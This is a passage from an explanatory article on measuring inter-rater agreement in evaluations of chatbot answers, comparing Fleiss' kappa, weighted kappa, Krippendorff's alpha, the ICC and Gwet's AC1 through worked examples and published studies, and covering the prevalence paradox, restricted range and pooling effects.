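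This is an improvement for small studies, which many chatbot evaluations are, but the boundaries are still arbitrary. With 252 responses and the same kappa of 0.304, the probability of at least "fair" agreement would be close to 100%, but the label would still have no particular meaning. Gwet thinks the choice of scale matters less than how researchers use it. He accepts the Landis–Koch and Altman scales but calls Fleiss's bad because its middle band is so wide that 0.40 and 0.75 get the same label.

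### Comparing agreement with another group of raters

Another approach is to compare a kappa with what other people achieve on the same task, instead of using fixed bands. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that the usual requirement of a kappa of at least 0.6 is unreasonable when a varied crowd judges something subjective. They cite values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 for comparing user satisfaction or preference.

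Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the emotions on faces in the same videos, using the same instructions and software, and made about four million judgements in total. Agreement depended heavily on the emotion. In Mexico City, kappa was 0.60 for love and 0.12 for awe. Agreement could also depend on the raters. For contemplation, kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Only the group of raters differed, so a label such as "slight" or "substantial" can hardly describe the task alone.

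Agreement within a group doesn't guarantee agreement between groups, so Wong and colleagues measured the second separately. Their cross-kappa pairs each rater in one group with each rater in the other:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / disagreement expected by chance)

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* has a small example in which two groups of two raters answer yes or no on four items. Pairing each answer from one group with each answer from the other on the same item gives four pairs per item, or 16 in total, and 4 of them (25%) differ. Pairing the answers regardless of item gives the disagreement expected by chance, which is 43.75%. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.4375, or 0.43.

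In the faces data, kappa for sadness was 0.51 in Mexico City and 0.52 in Budapest, and the cross-kappa was 0.47, so raters agreed with those in the other city almost as well as with one another. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 ("moderate") in Mexico City and 0.64 ("substantial") in Kuala Lumpur, but the cross-kappa was −0.03. Each group was reasonably consistent, but the two were apparently responding to different things.

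Low agreement within the groups limits how high cross-kappa can go. Wong and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalised version:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of group 1 × kappa of group 2)

Normalised cross-kappa is roughly the correlation that the two groups' average scores would have if they contained no random error. For awe, kappa was only 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, and cross-kappa was 0.08, but normalised cross-kappa was 0.69. Individual raters hardly agreed about awe, yet without random error the two cities' average scores would have tended to rise and fall together. From the 1977 scale, we would have learned only that agreement in each city was "slight".

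A study of AI responses could use this method by having a second, trusted group score a random sample of the same responses, with at least two ratings for each. If the main panel's kappa is 0.30 and the trusted group's is 0.35, then 0.30 may be close to the highest agreement the task allows. If the trusted group's kappa is 0.70, the panel may have had poor instructions or too little training, or it may be more diverse. If the panel agrees much more than the trusted group, its raters may have copied one another or followed an oversimplified rule. For ratings of empathy, experts in communication would be a natural choice for the trusted group.

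The method requires researchers to pay for a second set of ratings and to decide whom to trust. That decision is hard if the experts disagree among themselves or value different things from patients. Wong and colleagues had not worked out the large-sample behaviour of their coefficients, so researchers would have to estimate confidence intervals by resampling the data. The normalised figure also becomes unstable when either group's kappa is near zero, because the formula then divides by a very small number.

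### What "fair" is good for

The best defence of the labels is that people need some way to talk about these numbers. Most readers of a medical or AI paper don't know whether a kappa of 0.30 is high or low, and Gwet considers benchmarks essential for communicating results to a wide audience. The labels work well enough if everybody uses the same scale and prints the number next to the word. Readers who see "fair" then know not to expect raters to give the same scores.

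Bland points out that whether agreement is good enough depends on what the ratings are for, so the label "fair" can't mean that it was. A kappa of 0.30 would be alarming if one doctor's reading decided whether a patient had surgery, but it might be tolerable if researchers planned to average many people's scores over hundreds of chatbot answers.

A "fair" kappa is evidence that the raters agreed more than chance would predict, as long as its confidence interval excludes zero. The interval in the ten-response example barely does, since it starts at 0.03. If the interval includes zero, Gwet would call the agreement "poor" whatever the estimate, because the true value could be zero.

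Little else follows from the label, not even how often the raters agreed. With the chance agreement of 28% in our example, a "fair" kappa means that between 43% and 57% of pairs matched. If the scores were lopsided enough to raise chance agreement to 68%, "fair" would mean that between 75% and 81% matched.

The label "fair" also doesn't show whether the raters favoured the same AI system. In the ten-response example, where kappa was 0.304, all four raters gave System A a higher mean score than System B. Another panel with the same kappa could be evenly split over which system was better.

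## Does it matter that Fleiss' kappa ignores how far apart two scores are?

It often matters a great deal for ratings on a five-point scale, because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. In the ten-response example, 30 of the 60 pairs of scores don't match, but 28 of those 30 differ by only one point and the other two differ by two. So 97% of all the pairs are within a point of each other, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the label "fair" alone.

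### Why finer scales tend to lower kappa

Adding points to a scale gives raters more ways to miss each other. Suppose two raters score responses from 1 to 10 and always differ by exactly one point, with each neighbouring pair of scores (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) equally common. They never match, so kappa is slightly negative. If we merge neighbouring scores into broader categories, kappa rises quickly:

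| Scale | Exact matches | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points | 0% | 10% | −0.12 |
| Five points (1–2, 3–4 and so on) | 56% | 20% | 0.44 |
| Two points (1–5 and 6–10) | 89% | 50% | 0.78 |

The raters hold the same opinions in every row, but their scores match less often as the scale gets finer. Chance agreement also falls, which makes up for only part of the drop in kappa. The same effect in reverse raised Landis and Koch's kappas when they merged diagnostic classes.

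Most raters' scores vary somewhat, and a finer scale turns more of that variation into mismatches. A kappa of 0.30 on a ten-point scale may therefore reflect closer judgments than a kappa of 0.40 on a three-point scale. Using ten points wouldn't lower agreement among raters who could reliably tell ten levels of quality apart.

### Partial credit for close scores

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, proposed giving partial credit when two raters nearly agree. The two usual schemes are linear and quadratic weights. For two scores that are d points apart on a scale with k points, the credit is

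linear: 1 − d / (k − 1)

quadratic: 1 − d² / (k − 1)²

On a five-point scale, this gives:

| Distance between the scores | Fleiss' kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted kappa puts the average credit into the usual formula in place of the share of matches, for both observed and chance agreement. With quadratic weights, it is simpler to work from the differences:

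weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between raters on the same response / average squared difference expected by chance)

In the ten-response example, 28 of the 60 pairs have a squared difference of 1, two have a squared difference of 4, and the other 30 have 0. The average is 36/60, or 0.60. Two scores drawn at random from the pool have an average squared difference of 1.795, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.60/1.795, or 0.67. Linear weights use the plain differences, which average 0.533 within responses and 1.043 by chance, and give a weighted kappa of 0.49.

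Swapping the 2s and 5s in the example, which left Fleiss' kappa unchanged, lowers the quadratic version from 0.67 to 0.14.

Cohen's weighted kappa was for two raters. The weighted form of Fleiss' kappa used here, which works for any number of raters, comes from Xie, Gadepalli and Cheetham's *Reformulation and Generalisation of the Cohen and Fleiss Kappas* (2017). In their example, 14 raters sort ten subjects into five categories, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.21 without weights, 0.39 with linear weights and 0.54 with quadratic weights. Gwet's handbook also extends the weights to three or more raters, in the chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*.

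Kappa is usually lowest without weights, higher with linear weights and highest with quadratic weights. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two observers who rated a teacher on 35 items using a four-point scale. Cohen's kappa was 0.61 without weights, 0.68 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights.

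Weighting doesn't make studies with different scales comparable. *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) examined this problem. For the pair of raters who always differ by one point, kappa with quadratic weights is 0.93 on a ten-point scale, 0.88 on a five-point scale and 0.78 on a two-point scale. A finer scale raises their weighted kappa because one point becomes a smaller part of the scale, but it lowers their Fleiss' kappa.

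### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's coefficient starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers choose how to measure the disagreement between two scores. For unordered labels (nominal alpha), the disagreement is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For interval data, where each step on the scale is the same size, it is the squared difference between the scores.

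Ordinal alpha is for scores that have an order but may not have equal steps. It measures the distance between two scores by how many ratings lie between them, so a step between two common scores counts for more than a step to a rare one. The formula in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) adds up all the ratings from the lower score to the higher one, subtracts half of those at the two end points, and squares the result. In the ten-response example, raters gave fourteen 3s, thirteen 4s and six 5s. Before squaring, the distance from 3 to 4 is 13.5 (27 − 13.5) and the distance from 4 to 5 is 9.5 (19 − 9.5).

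In the example, ordinal alpha is 0.70 and interval alpha is 0.674, close to the 0.666 for Fleiss' kappa with quadratic weights. The last two differ slightly because alpha calculates chance agreement by drawing two scores from the pool without putting the first one back. For the same reason, nominal alpha is 0.32 and unweighted Fleiss' kappa is 0.30. These gaps nearly disappear with hundreds of ratings.

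According to Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha works with any number of raters, small samples and missing ratings. If Rater 4 had skipped response A2, Fleiss' kappa would drop to 0.229, but interval alpha would still be 0.67 because it keeps the other three scores for that response.

### The ICC for a single rater

To calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC), we first divide the variance in the scores into parts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the response, an effect of the rater and a leftover error. We have been calling the rater effect severity.

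To estimate the parts, we calculate three "mean squares", which measure how much the response averages vary, how much the rater averages vary and how much variation is left over. In the example they are 2.989, 1.767 and 0.137. With four raters and ten responses, the variances are:

- Responses: (2.989 − 0.137) / 4 = 0.713
- Raters: (1.767 − 0.137) / 10 = 0.163
- Leftover: 0.137

The absolute-agreement ICC counts severity as error, and the consistency ICC leaves it out:

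absolute agreement = 0.713 / (0.713 + 0.163 + 0.137) = 0.70

consistency = 0.713 / (0.713 + 0.137) = 0.84

More than half of the error variance in the example comes from differences in how severely the raters score. Rater 1 scores low and Rater 4 scores high, but they rank the responses in much the same order.

Both figures describe the scores of one rater, and the ICC for an average of several raters would be higher.

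Whether to report absolute agreement or consistency depends on how the researchers will use the scores. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports both. It uses absolute agreement for the human examiners, because students should get the same mark whoever grades them. It uses consistency to compare each AI grader with the human consensus, because a model that marks everybody 0.3 points too low is easy to correct by adding 0.3. Adding a constant wouldn't fix a model that ranks students in the wrong order.

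### Fleiss and Cohen's 1973 result

Kappa counts agreements and the ICC divides up variance, but the two are closely related. In 1973 Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed that, for two raters, Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights is equivalent to the absolute-agreement ICC, apart from a small difference that shrinks as the number of responses grows. This ICC includes systematic differences between raters as part of the variance.

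The reason is that squared differences are also what variance measures. As de Raadt and colleagues set out, the two-rater formulas are:

consistency ICC = 2 × covariance / (variance of rater 1 + variance of rater 2)

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of rater 1 + variance of rater 2 + [n / (n − 1)] × (difference between the raters' means)²)

The covariance measures how much the two raters' scores rise and fall together, and n is the number of responses. The formulas differ only in the last term, which penalises a difference in severity between the raters.

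Raters 1 and 4 show how much that term can matter. Each rater's scores have a variance of 0.767, their covariance is 0.544, and their means are 2.9 and 3.9. Their consistency ICC is 0.71, but their quadratic kappa is 0.41, close to their absolute-agreement ICC of 0.44. Quadratic kappa equals the consistency ICC only if the two raters have the same mean score, although Hallgren describes the two statistics as identical.

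Xie and colleagues extend the link to any number of raters. They show that Fleiss' kappa with quadratic weights exactly equals a version of the ICC that pools all the raters' scores. In the ten-response example, both equal the 0.67 we calculated earlier, a little below the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.70.

### Eight values for the same scores

The table below gives all the values for the ten-response example, along with the kappa of 0.70 that we got earlier by merging the scores into two groups.

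| Coefficient | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.30 | How often do raters give exactly the same score, beyond chance? |
| Fleiss' kappa, linear weights | 0.49 | How close are the scores, if a two-point gap is twice as bad as a one-point gap? |
| Fleiss' kappa, quadratic weights | 0.67 | How close are the scores, if a two-point gap is four times as bad? |
| Interval alpha | 0.67 | The same, with a small-sample correction and allowing for missing ratings |
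| Ordinal alpha | 0.70 | How close are the scores, if the steps on the scale may be unequal? |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.70 | How much of the variance in single scores comes from the responses, if severity counts as error? |
| ICC, consistency | 0.84 | How much comes from the responses, once we set severity aside? |
| Fleiss' kappa, "4 or 5" against "3 or less" | 0.70 | Do raters agree on whether a response scores at least a 4? |

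The raters seldom gave identical scores, but they usually came close and mostly ranked the responses alike. No single statistic gives the "true" level of agreement. For a study that compares average scores, however, close scores and similar rankings matter more than identical scores, so the 0.30 makes these ratings look worse than they are for that purpose.

### A study that reported both

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness and groundedness (whether the university's documents supported the answer), each on a scale from 0 to 2. Four questions had no groundedness score because a filter blocked them before the chatbot searched the documents.

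| Quality | All three raters gave the same score | Fleiss' kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 90% | 0.848 | 0.894 |
| Correctness | 56% | 0.519 | 0.687 |

Farinas and colleagues explain that Fleiss' kappa is lower because it counts neighbouring scores as full disagreement. The gap is wider for correctness because the raters often split between 1 and 2. One rater was also slightly stricter about correctness, with a mean score of 1.14, compared with 1.28 and 1.30 for the other two.

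Agreement on the correctness ratings is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by alpha on Landis and Koch's scale. The study reports both figures, so readers can see why the labels differ. The alpha of 0.687 is only just high enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's own thresholds.

The study also reports Cohen's kappa with linear weights, averaged over the three pairs of raters, at 0.87 and 0.60. Xie and colleagues give a formula that extends weighted kappa to more than two raters, but Farinas and colleagues write that it can't be extended this way and give that as their reason for averaging over pairs.

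### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics of weighted kappa object that researchers can choose whatever weights they like and that the usual weights make poor agreement look good. De Raadt and colleagues report that this arbitrary choice is widely considered a weakness, and that some methodologists advise against using weighted kappa at all. Studies that use different weights are also hard to compare.

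Quadratic weights give near misses almost full credit, 94% for a one-point gap on a five-point scale and 99% on a scale from 0 to 10. They also treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although a rater may see a much bigger difference between a dismissive answer and a neutral one than between a kind answer and a very kind one.

Generous partial credit for close scores doesn't guarantee a high kappa, because it also raises chance agreement. In the ten-response example, quadratic weights raise observed agreement from 0.50 to 0.96 and chance agreement from 0.28 to 0.89. Kappa goes up only if the raters' disagreements are smaller, on average, than disagreements between scores drawn at random.

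*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a study in which nine people rated an AI system's explanations of how a neural network works internally, using seven five-point scales. On average, 32% of pairs of ratings matched exactly and 78% were within one point, which the paper calls "strong practical agreement". But Fleiss' kappa averaged −0.02, Krippendorff's alpha 0.02 and the absolute-agreement ICC 0.07. Most scores were close to 4, so even unrelated ratings would usually have been within a point of each other.

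Agreement on these ratings was low even after allowing for how far apart the scores were. The paper attributes the low coefficients to experts, who scored more strictly than beginners, but the differences between the groups' averages would account for less than a tenth of the disagreement. The average score was 4.17 among beginners, 4.11 among people with intermediate knowledge and 3.76 among experts, while more than a fifth of pairs differed by two points or more.

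Ten Hove and colleagues found something similar in an invented data set in which four raters judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, and interval alpha was only 0.10.

Plain Fleiss' kappa also involves an arbitrary choice of weights, since it gives full credit for a match and none for anything else. On an empathy scale, this treats a 1 and a 4 as equally far from a 5, which is harder to defend than assuming equal steps between scores.

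Merging scores is another weighting scheme, and a crude one. Splitting the scale between 3 and 4 turns 21 of the 30 mismatches in the ten-response example into matches, because they are between a 2 and a 3 or between a 4 and a 5. A 3 against a 4 still counts as total disagreement. The result also depends heavily on where we split the scale:

| Split | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| 2 or less against 3 or more | 0.25 |
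| 3 or less against 4 or more | 0.70 |
| 4 or less against 5 | 0.35 |

A researcher who tried all three and reported the highest result could turn "fair" agreement into "substantial". Choosing weights or coefficients after seeing the results carries the same risk as choosing splits that way, so researchers should make these choices before they collect the ratings and give their reasons.

The choice among coefficients that account for the distance between scores often matters less than the critics suggest. De Raadt and colleagues simulated two raters using a five-point scale, and counted two coefficients as leading to the same conclusion if they were within 0.10 of each other. Quadratic kappa and the consistency ICC were that close in at least 93% of samples, even when the raters' means differed by half a standard deviation. When agreement was high, unweighted kappa was never that close to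 either.

Simpler figures reported beside the coefficient also help. *MAASAI* (2026) compares human scores with those of an AI judge on a scale from 0 to 5, using the share of exact matches, the share within one point and quadratic weighted kappa. For the ten-response example, these measures would be 50%, 97% and 0.67.

### When plain Fleiss' kappa is the right choice

Unordered labels have no distances between them. If raters classify chatbot errors as "wrong fact", "missing warning" or "rude tone", no two labels are closer than any others. MedCalc therefore instructs users of its online calculator, *Inter-rater agreement*, not to select weighted kappa for such data.

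*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses a different coefficient for each kind of rating. For annotators' grades on a scale from 0 to 4, it reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.571. When annotators instead picked the better of two answers, pairs of them agreed 72% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. Fleiss' kappa suits these picks because two picks are either the same or different, with no distance between them to measure.

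Exact agreement can also matter on an ordered scale if the scores trigger actions. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 skills for AI agents that do medical research and gave each a rank for what should happen to it. Their ranks matched for 37% of the skills and were within one rank for 75%. If neighbouring ranks lead to different decisions, the 37% is the relevant figure, and the experts' linearly weighted kappa of 0.27 includes partial credit for skills on which their decisions would have differed.

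If only one point on the scale triggers an action, the best choice is Fleiss' kappa with the scores split at that point. Suppose a hospital rewrites every chatbot answer that scores 2 or less for empathy. For the ten-response example, kappa for that decision is 0.25, even lower than the 0.30 for exact scores. The quadratic kappa of 0.67 would be misleading here because it counts a 2 and a 3 as 94% agreement, even though only the 2 would lead to a rewrite.

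## Can raters agree closely and still get a low kappa?

Raters can agree closely and still get a low kappa if they give almost every response the same score. Two such raters would match most of the time by chance, and kappa measures only the agreement beyond that.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a certain trait:

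| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The raters agree on 118 of the 125 people, or 94.4%. But 243 of their 250 answers are "yes", a share of 0.972, so chance agreement is 0.972² + 0.028², or 94.6%. Observed agreement is slightly lower, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.03.

Suppose the raters had the same seven disagreements, but in their 118 agreements both said yes 59 times and both said no 59 times. Observed agreement would still be 94.4%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.89.

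Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and many statisticians now call it the prevalence paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two pairs of raters. Each pair agrees on 85 of 100 cases, but Cohen's kappa is 0.70 for the pair that says "yes" about half the time and 0.32 for the pair that says it nearly 90% of the time.

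Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which raters get a higher kappa because they say "yes" at different rates. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases and each say "yes" to 60. Their Cohen's kappa is 0.17. If one says "yes" to 75 and the other to 45, and they still agree on 60, Cohen's kappa rises to 0.24. Fleiss' kappa is 0.17 both times because it pools the raters' answers, so it avoids this paradox but not the first one.

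### Equally skilled raters can get very different kappas

The word "paradox" seems fair if we think of kappa as a measure of the raters' skill. Gwet analyses two raters who are equally good at recognising a yes and a no, and whose errors are independent. Suppose each judges whether chatbot answers are safe and is right 95% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of the answers however many are really safe, but kappa depends heavily on that number:

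| Answers that are really safe | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 90.5% | 0 |

In the last row, every "unsafe" verdict is a mistake, and two raters who err independently agree on those verdicts only by chance. Kappa fell because the chatbot improved, while the raters stayed the same.

Kappa is also unstable when almost all ratings fall in one category. In Gwet's example, changing three of the 118 joint yeses to joint noes leaves observed agreement at 94.4% but raises kappa from −0.03 to 0.43, which is from "poor" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens call the use of kappa "precarious" in this situation because its standard error is typically large.

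Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each answer:

agreement on "no" = 2 × joint noes / (2 × joint noes + disagreements)

Agreement on "yes" is calculated the same way, using the cases where both raters said "yes". In Gwet's example, agreement is 97% on "yes" but 0% on "no", because the raters said "no" to seven people in total and never to the same person.

### High agreement and low kappa in two AI studies

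Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested how chatbots respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. Three clinicians checked replies from four models against yes-or-no criteria written for each conversation, such as whether the reply gave a crisis line. They made 2,908 such checks each, covering seven qualities:

| Quality | Criteria met | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
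| Includes disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.27 |
| Gives useful resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.77 |
| Avoids moralizing | 90% | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 85% | 84.4% | 0.39 |
| Calms the situation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Shows compassion | 75% | 79.7% | 0.46 |
| Recognises the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.33 |

The clinicians agreed most often about disclaimers, which have the second-lowest kappa. Models almost never gave the disclaimers and almost always avoided moralizing, so Rein and colleagues attribute the low kappas for both to the prevalence paradox. They write that clinicians agreed most on these two qualities, but their figures show more agreement on resources than on moralizing.

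The skew explains how kappa can be so low when agreement is so high, but it doesn't show that the clinicians could reliably spot the rare cases. The figures imply that when one clinician thought a reply was moralizing, or that it had an adequate disclaimer, another agreed only about 30% of the time. When one clinician said a reply had failed on resources, another agreed about 85% of the time.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more lopsided case. Thirty-seven professional raters judged whether chatbot messages contained behaviours that might make the chatbot seem human, with three raters for each of 924 messages. For explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI, raters agreed 95.57% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.101.

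For empathy, alpha was almost the same at 0.111, but the raters agreed only 55.57% of the time. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 95% for relationship references and 50% for empathy. Raters reported a relationship reference in only about 2.5% of their judgments, but they were split almost evenly over whether a message showed empathy.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute their low alphas partly to imbalance in the data. That fits the relationship references but can't explain the low alpha for empathy, where the data were hardly imbalanced and the raters disagreed a lot. A reader who saw only the two alphas couldn't tell these situations apart.

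Ibrahim and colleagues also included extra examples of the rarer behaviours. A random sample of messages would probably have produced even more lopsided scores.

### When all the responses are good

Raters who agree closely on a five-point scale can also get a low kappa, even if they don't give everything the same score. If all the responses are about equally good, the real differences between them may be smaller than the raters' ordinary inconsistencies. Statisticians call this restricted range. A bathroom scale that is sometimes off by half a kilogram is fine for ranking adults by weight but not newborn babies.

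The ten-response example shows how much this can lower kappa. Over both systems, Fleiss' kappa is 0.30. If we calculate it for each system separately, it almost vanishes:

| | System A | System B | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance agreement | 0.46 | 0.485 | 0.281 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The raters give the same score half the time in every column. Chance agreement is higher within each system because 60% of System A's scores are 4s and 60% of System B's are 3s.

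Yet every rater prefers System A, by a wide margin:

| | Mean for System A | Mean for System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Rater 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Rater 3 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Rater 4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

A kappa calculated within one system can't reflect this agreement, because it leaves out the other system's responses. Someone who saw only the 0.07 and 0.03 might conclude that the raters agreed about almost nothing.

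Kappa can still be low when close scores get partial credit. With quadratic weights, it is 0.67 over both systems combined, but only 0.17 within System A and 0.03 within System B.

The variance estimates behind the ICC show why. The variance between responses is 0.713 over both systems, but only 0.133 within System A and 0.067 within System B. The error left after allowing for rater severity hardly changes, at 0.137 overall, 0.142 within A and 0.158 within B. The raters are about as consistent within each system as they are over both, but the responses within a system differ much less.

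### Near-zero kappas from ten rheumatologists

Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026), in *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok 54 questions about pregnancy, family planning and breastfeeding with rheumatic disease. Ten rheumatologists scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety and completeness. The researchers then calculated kappa separately for each model.

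That gave 12 kappas, one for each model on each quality, ranging from −0.043 to 0.059. All 12 are close to zero, but the models' scores still differed significantly on all three qualities (p < 0.001). The mean scores were 4.24 for DeepSeek, 4.05 for ChatGPT, 3.75 for Grok and 3.46 for Gemini.

Restricted range probably explains part of this. The ten-rater averages for DeepSeek's answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the panel as a whole rated all 54 answers about equally good. Vossen and colleagues take this narrow spread as a sign of strong agreement among the raters, but averages can be nearly identical even if the individual scores behind them are far apart, and all three of DeepSeek's kappas were negative.

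Restricted range can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemini's averages for completeness varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.67, and kappa was still only 0.003.

Rater severity was another cause, as the study's own figures show. Vossen and colleagues report values of 0.165 to 0.548 for Kendall's W, which measures how closely a set of rankings agree. The test had nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of raters, whereas ranking the 54 answers would have given 53. The calculation must therefore have ranked the ten raters on each question, from harshest to most lenient. Vossen and colleagues interpret the values as agreement about the answers, but a high W here means that the same rheumatologists tended to be harsh throughout, which makes exact matches less likely.

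The study doesn't report a kappa over all four models. It would probably be somewhat higher, but the gain would be smaller than in the ten-response example, because the largest gap between the models' mean completeness ratings was about 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 between the systems in the example.

### Pooling different qualities can make kappa too high

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts judged the answers an AI assistant for chemists gave to 30 questions. They gave each answer one of three labels on each of four qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope.

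The average kappa for the four qualities is about 0.3, but it was 0.54 when Granqvist and colleagues calculated it from all the judgments together. They explain that differences between the qualities raise the pooled figure, and they advise interpreting each quality separately.

The DistressBench figures show how large this effect can be. Kappa was 0.21 for moralizing, where chatbots met 90% of the criteria, and 0.27 for disclaimers, where they met 5%. If we pooled equal numbers of judgments on the two, about half would be "met" and chance agreement would fall to 50%. Observed agreement would be 89%, and kappa would be 0.79.

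Most of this apparently "substantial" agreement would come from the clinicians all knowing that chatbots rarely moralize or give disclaimers. They would be no better at telling one reply from another. Across all seven qualities, Rein and colleagues report a pooled kappa of 0.640 and an average kappa of 0.434.

Pooling two AI systems raises kappa in the same way, but it is easier to justify in a study that compares the systems, because the raters are supposed to detect the difference between them. The pooled kappa would be misleading for someone who wanted the same raters to pick out System A's worst answers, since the relevant kappa for that task is 0.07.

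A researcher could also raise a pooled kappa by adding a terrible chatbot to the comparison. The raters would agree that its answers were bad, and kappa would go up even if the raters still couldn't tell the better chatbots apart. Studies that pool systems should therefore also report kappa within each system.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid the prevalence paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

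AC1 = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − e)

For yes-or-no ratings, e = 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yeses. For more categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* takes each category's share p, adds up p(1 − p) across all categories, and divides the total by the number of categories minus one.

In Gwet's model, raters know the right answer for some cases and guess on others, and only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. The formula for yes-or-no ratings follows in three steps:

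1. If at least one of two raters guesses by flipping a coin, they match half the time.
2. Nobody knows how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers are spread. Pure guessing would give equal numbers of yeses and noes, so lopsided answers suggest that there was little guessing. His estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers are the same.
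3. Half of 4p(1 − p) is 2p(1 − p), the chance term.

In the example with 125 people, the estimated share of cases with a guess is 4 × 0.972 × 0.028, or 11%, so chance agreement is about 5%. AC1 is (0.944 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.054), or 0.94, compared with a kappa of −0.03.

The argument for AC1 is that raters may say "yes" to nearly everything because "yes" is nearly always right, yet kappa counts most of their agreement as chance. For the skilled raters who were right 95% of the time, AC1 stays between 0.81 and 0.90 however many of the answers are safe.

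Rein and colleagues prefer AC1 for their skewed criteria, and this choice changes which quality appears to have the lowest agreement. Moralizing has the lowest kappa, but its AC1 is 0.83, and disclaimers have an AC1 of 0.92. Recognising distress has the lowest AC1, at 0.60, and also had the lowest percent agreement among the clinicians.

### The case against AC1

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 uses as chance agreement, is how often two independent raters with the same rating habits would disagree. As scores become more lopsided, this expected disagreement falls and expected agreement rises, so for a given percent agreement, AC1 goes up and kappa goes down.

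AC1 can be high even when the ratings are uninformative. In Hallgren's example, two people each diagnose 10% of cases at random and so agree on 82% of them. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of cases and never say "no" to the same one. These raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible when each says "yes" that often. Their AC1 is still 0.76, while their Cohen's kappa is −0.11.

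Gwet's model doesn't cover these raters, because it assumes that anyone who guesses is equally likely to choose either answer. Gwet acknowledges that this may not always be true. The assumption is questionable for chatbot ratings, since a tired rater seems more likely to give everything a 4 than to pick scores at random.

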